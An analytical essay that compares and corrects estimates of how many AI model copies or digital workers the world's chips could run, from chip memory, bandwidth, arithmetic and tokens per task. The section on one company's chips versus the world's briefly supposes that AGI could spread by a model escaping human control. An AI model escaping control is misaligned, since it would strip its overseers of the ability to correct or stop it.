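In the first four rows, models from larger training runs need more compute to run. Karnofsky combined the largest training run with a model that needs less compute to run than Davidson's GPT-6. If a language model took 10^30 FLOP to train and followed the Chinchilla rule, one human equivalent would need about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and the training compute would be enough for about 17 million human-years. Steinhardt made nearly the same correction and got 18 million. The correction doesn't change Karnofsky's conclusion, since he expected the AI systems to earn money and rent more hardware anyway.

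### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a shorter version of the argument in an essay of October 2024. He wrote that a company could reuse the resources that trained a powerful model to run millions of instances of it, given the cluster sizes expected by about 2027, and that each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated all three figures in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he also asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027. The passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives this country a population of 50 million, but the figure is part of a thought experiment about national security, and Amodei didn't derive it from a number of chips.

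The figure of "millions" of instances looks easy to reach. A projection made with Epoch AI's published code puts the largest training run of 2027 at about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP. Chips that could complete that run in 100 days could run a million instances at 33 tokens a second each, even if each token took over 20 times as much computing as Epoch AI's highest guess for GPT-5.

Amodei's speed estimate is more doubtful. His evidence was that models write a page in about 20 seconds, 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If a page has 500 words, the model writes 25 words a second, which is nearly 30 times average typing speed but only two and a half to four times the speed of human thought, at the rates Davidson and Steinhardt used. By that measure, a few million instances would equal something like 10 million people working around the clock. Amodei's multiplier would make it tens or hundreds of millions.

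### One year, several methods

In November 2024, participants in an AI safety course at the training organisation BlueDot Impact applied several methods to the same projected training runs. They wanted to know how many copies of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) a developer could run, where AGI means a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do. For 2030 they assumed a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, which implies chips doing about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. At 13.3 tokens (10 words) a second per person, their methods give:

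| Assumption about running costs | Round-the-clock equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|
| A token's cost rises in proportion to training compute, at GPT-3's ratio | 7,800 |
| The same, at GPT-4's ratio | 52,000 to 520,000 |
| An H100 runs the 2030 model at a hundredth of GPT-4's speed | 20 million |
| The same, with better use of memory | 65 million |
| One AGI needs as much computing as a human brain | 22 million |
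| A token costs the same as in 2024 | 6.1 billion |

The highest figure is nearly 800,000 times the lowest. Almost all of the gap comes from the compute needed per token in 2030, which is 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP in the first row and about 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP in the last. The choice of human token rate matters much less. The group tried four rates, from typing speed to Davidson's 10 words a second, and the highest is 11.5 times the lowest.

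The two lowest estimates deserve little weight because they assume a constant ratio between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it for one token. That ratio is three times the number of training tokens, so it rises as developers train on more data. In the group's own figures, it rises at least sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. (The ratios published for GPT-4 are a hundred times too small, though the populations are right.) The group called this its least appealing method.

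The highest estimate, 6.1 billion for 2030, assumes that better algorithms will fully offset the extra compute needed to run larger models, as Aschenbrenner assumed for 2027. For 2027 the same method gives 125 million, close to the 100 million of *Situational Awareness*. For the 2030 estimate to hold, a model trained with 9,000 times GPT-4's compute would have to take no more compute to run than a model of 2024. Davidson's method, which includes no such offset, gives about 21 million for 2030. The three middle estimates are close to this, two of them because they are chip-based and also assume that a model with 10,000 times the training compute has 100 times the parameters.

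The group's final step allows for models that need more tokens than a person to do the same work. They call this "capabilities per token". A value of 0.1 means that the model needs ten times as many tokens, so a fleet can run a tenth as many AGIs. But the printed formula has this backwards:

population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token)

Multiplying the compute needed to run an AGI by 0.1 would increase the estimated population tenfold. The formula should instead divide that compute by capabilities per token, as the group's table in effect does. When capabilities per token is 0.1, the brain method's estimate falls from 22 million to about 2 million, and the 6.1 billion estimate falls to 611 million.

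The lowest value in the table is 0.00001, which would reduce the brain method's estimate to 220 AGIs. Epoch AI's token counts for GPT-5 on hour-long software tasks suggest a value between about 0.03 and 0.3, so for such tasks the correction would divide the estimate by roughly 3 to 30.

The group also averaged its estimates across all years and got 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. Neither average is a forecast for a particular year, and the group advised readers to pick a year instead. The larger average is high mostly because the flat-cost method gives estimates in the billions for the 2030s.

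### Dividing by the human brain

The brain method is the only one that requires no assumption about tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. The BlueDot group divided the compute of their projected fleets by this number and got 28,000 AGIs for 2025 and 449,000 for 2027. Their flat-cost method gives 7.8 million and 125 million for the same years, about 280 times as many.

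Carlsmith's estimate assumes "the right software, which may be very hard to create". Nobody knows how to write a program that uses 10^15 FLOP per second as well as a brain does, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much computing a language model uses. At 10 tokens a second, a model would need 50 trillion active parameters to use 10^15 FLOP per second. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion, so at the same speed it would use between a thousandth and a 170th as much computing.

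The brain method would undercount AI researchers if a model far smaller than 50 trillion parameters could do a researcher's job, and overcount them if the model had to write hundreds of tokens for each one that a person thinks. It agrees with the other methods for 2030 mostly by coincidence, because language models that keep growing by the Chinchilla rule reach about 40 trillion parameters around then. Before that date the brain method gives lower numbers than Davidson's, and afterwards it gives higher ones.

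The brain figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Karnofsky used 10^14 FLOP per second for human-level AI and considered it well within the error bars of Cotra's report, whose central estimate is ten times higher. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also prefers 10^14 for the brain.

### One company's chips or the world's

Byrnes's larger objection to the BlueDot estimates was that they count only the chips that trained the AGI. The group had argued that a company with AGI couldn't easily get more chips, because its competitors would be buying up computing power too, and that a government with AGI would keep it on its own secure machines.

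Byrnes replied that competition would have the opposite effect. If one company's AI can do any remote job, the company can earn revenue from rented chips, outbid the cloud providers' other customers and use the profits to rent more. If two companies have such an AI, they bid against each other, and the chips run AGI whoever wins. Byrnes accepted that a government might refuse to use outside machines, but expected this to delay the spread by only a few months unless the government used its lead to stop everyone else. AGI could also spread if someone leaked the model or it escaped human control.

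Steinhardt estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 0.01% of the world's computing power, so counting all of that power would multiply Davidson's 300,000 copies by up to 10,000. He expected later training runs to take a larger share, and thought a company with a strong reason could get perhaps ten times the chips it had trained on. The BlueDot group allowed for a smaller increase, by a factor of two if the developer stops training and up to four if several projects reach AGI.

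80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that if current models could do the work of a mid-level engineer, the computing power already in the world's data centres could match the output of millions of engineers working on AI research.

Byrnes's argument is convincing for the total number of AGIs, but less so for the number of AI researchers. The company in his argument rents chips because AI workers earn more than the chips cost, and most of those workers would work for paying customers. The number doing AI research grows only if the company spends some of the proceeds on it. If a model leaked, though, anyone with enough chips could set up a research laboratory, and limiting the original developer's chips would not stop them.

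## Estimates from chip memory and bandwidth

Besides doing the arithmetic, a chip running a language model has to store the model's parameters and a record of the text so far, called the KV cache. Copies of the model on the same chip can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own cache. Memory size therefore limits the number of copies, because the caches have to fit in the space the parameters leave free. Bandwidth limits their speed, because the chip reads the parameters and all the caches each time the copies write one more token. Suppose a chip has 100 GB of memory and reads 3,000 GB a second, the parameters take 60 GB, and each cache takes 2 GB. The chip can hold 20 copies. With all 20 running, it can read its full memory 30 times a second, so each copy writes at most 30 tokens a second. With only five copies, it has 70 GB to read each time, so each can write at most about 43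 tokens a second.

The number of sessions a server can run can drop abruptly when memory is short. The parameters of Kimi K3, an open model, take up 1.4 TB. According to aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has 1.5 TB, which leaves no working room for caches. A server with eight B300s has 2.3 TB, costs about 20% more, and ran 16 coding sessions at once.

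### Six per cent of the leading company's chips

Dean based his count of AI researchers on these two limits. He made the count for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario he co-wrote. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such a system, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

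The number of chips comes from four steps:

1. The world's stock of AI chips grows from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year.
2. The leading company uses 15% to 20% of the stock by then, up from about 5% at the end of 2024. Its average for the last quarter of 2027 is 15 million H100e.
3. It gives 6% of its chips to research agents, which is about 1 million H100e after rounding up.
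4. All of these are inference chips of the company's own design. Each equals 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in bandwidth and has 17.8 TB of memory, so the company needs 10,000 of them.

The growth rate in the first step combines a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency with a 1.65-fold yearly increase in production. Dean expected two bottlenecks in production: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). He thought the capacity for each could double every year, but lowered his estimate to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to make. The combined rate of about 2.2-fold a year may be too low, because Emberson found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

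The table below gives Dean's forecast for each quarter of 2027. The last column converts the forecast into round-the-clock equivalents, using his rate of 10 words a second for human thought.

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips for research agents, H100e | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Parameters | Round-the-clock equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 5.2 million |
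| Second | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 8.7 million |
| Third | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 13.5 million |
| Fourth | 1 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 19.4 million |

The model shrinks because Dean expected AI researchers to find ways to reproduce a large model's abilities in a much smaller one. In the forecast, the best model loses four-fifths of its parameters in the same year that it goes from the level of a median human researcher to far above any human.

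These copy counts are much smaller than Aschenbrenner's 100 million, but the forecast assumes far more output per chip. In the last quarter, the research agents generate 258 million tokens a second on 1 million H100e. Aschenbrenner's 15 million A100-equivalents, about 5 million H100e, generate 139 million. Dean's number is smaller because he counts copies instead of human equivalents and assigns them a much smaller share of the fleet. If OpenBrain gave half its chips to research agents, as Aschenbrenner assumed, it could run 5 million copies, equal to about 160 million people working around the clock.

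The implied cost is also very low. Dean puts the cost of owning each inference chip at $600,000, so 10,000 chips cost $6 billion, or $10,000 for each of the 600,000 copies. Over four years, that is $0.29 an hour for a copy that thinks 32 times as fast as a person. An hour of thought at human speed therefore costs less than one cent, about a twentieth of Aschenbrenner's $0.18.

Dean labels the parts of the forecast by how much evidence they have. He calls the sections on chip production and on each company's share "uncertain but informed", and the section that contains the 6% "a best guess not an informed forecast". He also labels the section on copies and speed "uncertain but informed", but warns elsewhere that it depends heavily on the scenario's fast progress. He says he "naively" predicted 10 trillion parameters, from a training run about 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and could only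 speculate about how the company would balance the number of copies against their speed. The 300,000 copies in the first quarter therefore depend on at least three guesses, about the share of chips, the size of the model and the preferred speed.

### From 440,000 slow copies to 1,000 fast ones

To find the range of choices open to the company, Dean worked out two extremes for 1,000 of the inference chips, which is a quarter of the research fleet in early 2027. At one extreme the company runs as many copies as memory allows:

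1. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 10 trillion parameters fill 5 TB of each chip.
2. That leaves 12.8 TB. After 1.8 TB for other purposes, 11 TB remains for caches.
3. Each copy keeps 20,000 tokens of text in its cache, and the model has 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. By Dean's calculation, 440 caches fit.
4. For each token, the chip reads 5 TB of parameters and 11 TB of caches. At 720 TB a second, it can do this 45 times a second.

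The 1,000 chips then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, only about three times the speed of human thought.

At the other extreme, the company spreads each set of parameters over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it. The ten chips read 5.3 TB for each token with a combined bandwidth of 7,200 TB a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. The company has 100 such groups, so it runs 1,000 copies. Each copy is 30 times as fast as before, but the fleet's total output falls from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, a factor of about 15.

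The forecast for the first quarter lies between the extremes. Dean doesn't give the settings behind it, but four chips sharing one set of parameters among 300 copies would produce exactly the forecast speed. Together, the four chips read 2,880 TB a second, and each token requires reading 12.5 TB, which gives 230 tokens a second. Six chips and 400 copies give 288 tokens a second for the second quarter, compared with Dean's 290.

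In this arrangement, going from 45 to 230 tokens a second reduces the fleet's output by only 13%, but going from 230 to 1,350 reduces what is left by another 92%. The second loss is larger because the chips have to read much more data for each token they write. They read 36 GB per token at 45 tokens a second, with 440 copies on one chip, and 42 GB at 230, with 300 copies on four chips. At 1,350, with ten copies on ten chips, they read about 530 GB, because so few copies share each read of the parameters. Steinhardt's rule, that a fivefold speed-up reduces output by more than half, is therefore too pessimistic about the first increase and too optimistic about the second.

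### Cache size and arithmetic speed

The third step of the many-copies calculation contains an error or an unstated assumption. A standard language model keeps a cache of two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer. With the layers Dean describes, each token needs 2 × 50,000 × 250, or 25 million, numbers. At 4 bits each, they take 12.5 MB, so the cache for a text of 20,000 tokens takes 250 GB. A chip with 11 TB to spare has room for 44 such caches. The 440 copies fit only if each cache takes at most 25 GB.

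Dean also uses 25 GB at the fast extreme, where ten caches add about 0.3 TB to the 5 TB of parameters. With caches of 250 GB, the ten chips would have to read 7.5 TB for each token, and the speed would drop from 1,350 tokens a second to 960. Dean either assumed a tenfold saving in cache size without mentioning it or made a tenfold error in the calculation.

Without the saving, four chips in the early 2027 forecast would have room for 236 caches instead of 300, and would have to read so much data that each copy would slow from 230 tokens a second to 45. The research agents would write about 11 million tokens a second in total, less than a sixth of the forecast's 69 million.

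However, a saving of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the open model Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version of its keys and values, which takes about 265 MB for 8,500 tokens of text. It stores roughly 512 numbers per token in each layer. If a model with 250 layers did the same, at 8 bits per number, its cache for 20,000 tokens would take 2.6 GB, a tenth of the size Dean needs. A model as wide as his would probably store more per layer, but its cache could be several times larger and still be small enough for his estimate.

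Long texts could use up that room. Research agents read code, papers and experiment logs, so they may need far more than 20,000 tokens of context. A cache that takes 25 GB at 20,000 tokens would take 160 GB at 128,000 tokens, and each chip could hold 68 copies instead of 440.

Dean's method also leaves out the limit on how much arithmetic a chip can do. He treats bandwidth as the most direct measure of inference speed, which is reasonable when a few copies share a chip. With hundreds of copies, the chip does hundreds of times as much arithmetic each time it reads the parameters, and this can become what limits its speed. A model with 10 trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token. At 440 copies and 45 tokens a second each, the chip would have to do 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A chip equal to 100 H100s can do 10^17 at 16-bit precision and perhaps four times that at 4-bit precision,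 so even at 4-bit precision it would have to run constantly at its theoretical maximum.

The quarterly forecast has the same problem until the AI model shrinks. It requires 86% of the chips' peak 4-bit speed in the first quarter and 97% in the second, but only 26% in the fourth. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, and in the best fit the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed. At 65%, output in the first quarter would be about 25% lower than Dean forecast.

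That reduction covers only the tokens the agents write. Chips also do arithmetic on every new token an agent reads, including those in files it opens and in test results. If an agent read eight new tokens for each one it wrote, the same amount of arithmetic would support only about a ninth as much writing. This is a more serious problem for the early-2027 figures than the cache, because engineers already know how to compress caches.

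Dean's speeds are also ambitious. His quarterly forecasts range from 230 to 430 tokens a second, and his fast extreme is 1,350. Epoch AI's fit includes a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds for each pass through the model, from communication between chips and other overheads. That delay alone would limit a copy to 200 passes a second, or 200 tokens if each pass produces one. Developers can get more tokens from each pass with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed, which would allow about 600 tokens a second. Today's methods could therefore reach Dean's quarterly speeds, but not 1,350.

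### Different counts within *AI 2027*

Dean's summary gives a higher figure than his quarterly forecast. It has the leading company running about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, on the same 6% of its chips. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", meaning it codes as well as the best human engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and colleagues equate these copies with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed.

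| Count | Date in 2027 | Copies | Speed, as a multiple of human thought | Round-the-clock equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly forecast | First quarter | 300,000 | 17 | 5.2 million |
| Scenario, Agent-3 | March | 200,000, counted as 50,000 coders | 30 | 1.5 million |
| Quarterly forecast | Third quarter | 500,000 | 27 | 13.5 million |
| Scenario, Agent-4 | September | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million |
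| Quarterly forecast | Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 32 | 19.4 million |
| Summary of the forecast | End of year | 1 million | 50 | 50 million |

The scenario's September total differs from the quarterly forecast's by only about a tenth, although OpenBrain runs fewer, faster copies in the scenario. For March, the scenario gives a lower figure than the forecast, partly because the scenario counts four copies as one top coder.

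The summary is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it implies 2.6 times the output of the fourth-quarter forecast on the same chips. This may be because the quarterly figures are averages, while the summary describes the last days of December, after further progress. But 1 million copies, each writing 500 words (667 tokens) a second and reading a 25 GB cache for every token, would need about 16.7 million TB a second of bandwidth, and the 10,000 chips have only 7.2 million. The summary's figure is possible only if the caches have shrunk to less than half their earlier size, so the quarterly forecast of 600,000 copies is the better number to quote.

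### Agents on all the chips shipped through 2027

Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, published an estimate for the whole world's chips on 2 October 2026. Stewart cites it as "How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?" and reports that about 30 to 170 million agents could run at once if they all used frontier models. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model.

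Li started from memory because the supply of HBM limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Li and Bye explain the calculation in their summary of the report:

1. Project how much HBM suppliers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many Nvidia GB300s, each with 288 GB, that memory would be enough for. The result is a number of GB300-equivalents.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300-equivalent can run at once, according to tests of real models on real chips.

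Each running session, for example of the coding tool Claude Code, counts as one agent, so a job split among ten parallel sessions counts as ten agents. The estimate assumes that every chip runs agents and none are kept for training or experiments. Li and Bye caution that delays in building data centres could hold up the hardware.

Data on past memory shipments are also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates the HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips by multiplying each chip's quarterly shipments by its known bandwidth. But Nvidia combines the H100 and H200, which have different memory, in its financial reports, so Epoch AI had to model the changeover between them from six public data points.

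The third step depends on a kind of test that became available only in 2026. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark, which Artificial Analysis' *All articles* lists under June 2026, replays recorded sessions of real coding agents and measures how many a system can serve at once while meeting speed targets. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* covers similar tests, including one with 384 simultaneous agent sessions on eight B300s, or 48 per chip.

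The choice of model changes Li's estimate by a factor of 11 to 63 on the same hardware. If a chip can run 48 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, it can run only about one to four on a frontier model. aistack measured similar numbers for two large open models, with three sessions per B200 for GLM-5.2 and two per B300 for Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5 has the lowest count of the five models Li compared, at 30 to 60 million agents.

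Sessions can also be slow. The 16 Kimi K3 sessions in aistack's test wrote a combined 122 tokens a second, or fewer than eight each. At Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second for human thought, the 16 agents equal about 12 people. The median task took 38 minutes, roughly eight times as long as with Claude Code. A commercial service with larger groups of chips would be faster, but the test shows that the number of concurrent agents is a poor measure of their combined output.

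The same test gives a rough hardware cost per agent-hour. Dean puts the cost of owning a B200 at $50,000. If a B300 costs 20% more, the eight-chip server costs $480,000, or $30,000 for each Kimi K3 session. Over four years of constant use, that is about $0.86 an hour, compared with the roughly $50 that Li and Bye's figures imply at public prices for frontier models. Kimi K3 solved 86% of the coding tasks, against 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, although aistack warns that Kimi K3's developers may have trained it on the same tasks. The comparison supports the earlier conclusion that public prices are many times the cost of running the chips.

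Li's and Dean's counts are compatible when they cover the same chips. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's research agents use about 1% of the world's chip stock at the end of 2027. One per cent of Li's total is between 300,000 and 1.7 million frontier agents, a range that includes Dean's 600,000. But the agents' speeds are very different. The frontier models that Epoch AI checked in May 2026 wrote between 30 and 60 tokens a second for their users, so Dean's copies, at 430 tokens a second, would do roughly ten times as much thinking as the same number of today's agents.

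They would also be much better at research. Li counted sessions of current models, which can't yet replace a researcher. Stewart reports that Epoch AI built a benchmark, InnovationEval, to test whether frontier models could automate AI research, and that the answer was "not yet". In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If a better model needs more memory or more arithmetic than Fable 5, the same chips will run fewer than 30 million sessions of it.

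### How much text the world's chips can write

In its May 2026 compute-crunch analysis, Epoch AI estimated total output in tokens, so it did not have to define an agent. It assumed that Kimi K2.6 ran on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token, and it is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025.

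A GB200 rack holds 72 chips and can read the model's 500 GB of parameters in just under a millisecond. It must do so for every token, whether it serves one user or hundreds. Each extra user adds a cache to read and some arithmetic. If every request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack's total output rises until it has about 870 users. Beyond that point the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and each new user slows the others down without raising total output.

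The rack would have enough memory for the caches of about 46,000 such users, so with a compressed cache and short texts, arithmetic limits useful output long before memory does. Dean's calculation leaves out this arithmetic limit. In theory, one rack could write about 640,000 tokens a second with speculative decoding. Epoch AI lowered this to 400,000 after adjusting for the performance of real servers, including a bandwidth of only 30% of the advertised figure.

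The totals for all the racks depend mostly on the length of the text. The last two columns convert these totals into the number of copies running at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considered acceptable to users, and the equivalent number of people, assuming a person thinks at 10 tokens a second.

| Input and output per request, tokens | World output, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second | Round-the-clock equivalents |
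|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 2 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 600 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 50 million |

Longer texts reduce the output 40-fold on the same chips with the same model. Epoch AI considers 25,000 tokens typical of coding agents, while long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. A researcher's work probably resembles the long sessions. But the estimate for 128,000 tokens may be too low for agents, because Epoch AI assumed that the chip has to process the whole input for each request. An agent in the middle of a session already has most of that text in its cache.

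Epoch AI expects this output to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and length of text. Memory bandwidth is growing slightly faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so in the long run arithmetic speed will limit output. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as the heaviest users at Apple and Meta, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips of 2025 could not supply the upper figure for long sessions.

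Epoch AI predicts that a shortage will raise the price of tokens from large models and that everyday users will move to smaller ones. A company would then give up more revenue for every chip it kept for its own research.

### What H100-equivalents miss

Two chips with the same H100e rating can run very different numbers of agents. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but by Dean's figures it has a third more bandwidth and more than 50% more memory. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the arithmetic speed and memory of a GB200 rack but the same bandwidth, so it can hold more copies but can't read their caches any faster. In SemiAnalysis' tests, the B300 produced more output than the B200 because of its extra memory, but the two had about the same performance per dollar.

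Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, is an extreme case. Dean lists it with 5,800 times the bandwidth of an H100 but only 44 GB of memory, about half as much as an H100 has. It can run a small model very fast. But a company would need 114 of them, at $2 million to $3 million each, to hold the 5 TB of parameters in his 10-trillion-parameter model, and more to hold the caches.

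Li designed the Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, to capture these differences. The index matters most for long-range forecasts, because the error from counting only arithmetic grows over time. If the growth rates Li measured held for a second year, an old estimate scaled up by arithmetic alone would go from being too low by a factor of nearly 1.8 to being too low by a factor of three. A limit on AI research written in H100e would loosen at the same pace, since by then each permitted H100e would run about three times as many agents as when the rule was written.

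## Estimates from tokens in use and tokens per task

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could supply the work of about 7 million "digital workers" on existing chips, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided an estimate of the tokens OpenAI could produce in a day by the number GPT-5 needs to do a person's day of work. Unlike the forecasts for 2027 and 2030, this calculation is based partly on measurements of finished work.

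### How many tokens OpenAI produces

Epoch AI estimated the daily total in two ways. One starts from the chips:

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, judging by press reports, and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models.
2. At 8-bit precision an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 12% of that speed, which is within Epoch AI's range for inference, the 480,000 do about 10^25 FLOP a day.
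3. GPT-5 takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips can produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other method starts from ChatGPT's traffic. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, which suggests about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for API customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median for the two methods combined is 19 trillion.

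The number of chips gives an estimate of OpenAI's capacity, and the number of messages gives an estimate of how much of it customers were already using. If both estimates are right, OpenAI had little spare capacity and could have put 7 million digital workers on research only by shutting down ChatGPT.

The traffic figure may well be too high. Epoch AI found its total similar to Google's, which it put at 35 trillion tokens a day. But in May 2026 Epoch AI noted that Google's figures very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write. If the models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumed then, Google's models were writing only about 4 trillion a day.

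The same analysis cites an estimate of 5 billion tokens a second for all AI providers, or about 48 trillion written tokens a day at that ratio. Use was growing about tenfold a year, so the world total in the autumn of 2025 would have been perhaps 10 to 20 trillion a day. Epoch AI, however, had attributed 19 trillion to OpenAI alone. The comparison isn't decisive, because short chats have less input than this ratio implies, and the capacity estimate doesn't depend on it.

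### From tokens to workers

At 380 words a minute, eight hours of human thought comes to about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this gives 80 million workers, assuming a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI also tried a method that doesn't need this assumption. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human-hour on METR's software tasks, or 800,000 to 8 million per eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by these daily figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

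The measured tasks are much better evidence than a guess at the rate of human thought, because both the person and the model had to produce a working result.

Epoch AI combined the two approaches because the number of tokens needed varies so much between types of work. Its median of 7 million is almost the same as the midpoint of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, 7.5 million. An equal average of the two approaches on that scale would have been about 25 million, so the thinking-speed figure seems to have affected the upper end of the interval more than the median.

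The interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers, a factor of 750. If the supply is 19 trillion tokens, an hour of human work takes about 6 million tokens at the lower number of workers and about 8,000 at the higher.

The 7 million work eight-hour days, so they equal about 2.3 million working around the clock. Epoch AI later raised its estimate of OpenAI's fleet to 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, in the research behind its data explorer on who uses AI chips. If OpenAI still used 44% of that fleet to run models, it could have run about 11 million eight-hour GPT-5 workers.

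In its original post, Epoch AI wrongly called the brain method's count of about 100,000 workers around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of seven million. The correct ratio is 70. The 500 may come from an earlier draft with an estimate of 50 million, which would fit the "tens of millions of digital workers" in the post's subtitle. The real gap is even smaller because the brains in this calculation work 24 hours a day. Counted as round-the-clock workers, Epoch AI's estimate is 2.3 million, 20 times the brain method's count of about 116,000.

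### Half an H100-hour for an hour of expert work

The blogger Casey Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, used METR's tasks too, but converted them into chips through prices:

1. In METR's study, about $80 of AI use at API prices did what would take a person 13 hours, or about $6 for each human-hour.
2. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so an hour of expert work takes about half an H100-hour.
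3. The world had about 4 million H100e at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million human-hours of work every hour.

Milkweed compared the 8 million with the world's 1 billion knowledge workers and concluded that AI could add about 1% to their number, even if it could do all their tasks. Converted to 40-hour weeks, however, the 8 million equal about 34 million people, or 3.4% of knowledge workers.

The conversion is accurate only if the seller marks up tokens as much as Amazon marks up chips. If an H100 cost $3 an hour, in line with Aschenbrenner's $1 for an A100, $6 would buy two hours on an H100 instead of half an hour, and the count would fall to 2 million. If the tokens cost much less to produce than they sold for, the count would rise again.

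Epoch AI's median is 4.9 human-hours for each hour of an H100e, compared with Milkweed's two. The estimates are close, considering that Epoch AI calculated the compute used from a guess at GPT-5's size and Milkweed inferred it from prices. Their closeness doesn't show whether METR's tasks are a good sample of research, because both estimates depend on those tasks.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support? (2026)* gives 6.8 million AI workers for early 2026, almost the same number as Epoch AI's estimate, but for the whole world instead of one company. Each works a 40-hour week and writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 360,000 an hour, which is well inside the range for METR's tasks. The worldwide number is no higher because the paper uses a smaller supply of tokens. Its 6.8 million workers together write about 13 trillion a day, less than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI.

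### What the task measurements leave out

METR's tasks are easier to delegate to a model than most research. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are mainly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

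The human times are probably too long as well. METR hired skilled contractors who had never seen the project, so a "two-hour" task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the code would finish sooner, so a model needs more than 100,000 to 1 million tokens to replace an hour of that person's time.

Failed attempts also use tokens. METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again helps only on the tasks with mixed results, and no number of tokens can replace an hour of human work on the tasks it always fails.

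Epoch AI therefore counts the 7 million as workers only on tasks that AI can already do. AI is much cheaper than people on those tasks. For example, Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer.

A count of digital workers also leaves out the time people spend steering the agents and checking their work. OpenAI found that its researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

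The treatment of long texts could raise or lower the estimate. GPT-5 would need over five hours to write a million tokens at 50 tokens a second, but METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Most of the tokens in a run that large must therefore be text the model reads, such as code, test results and its own earlier work.

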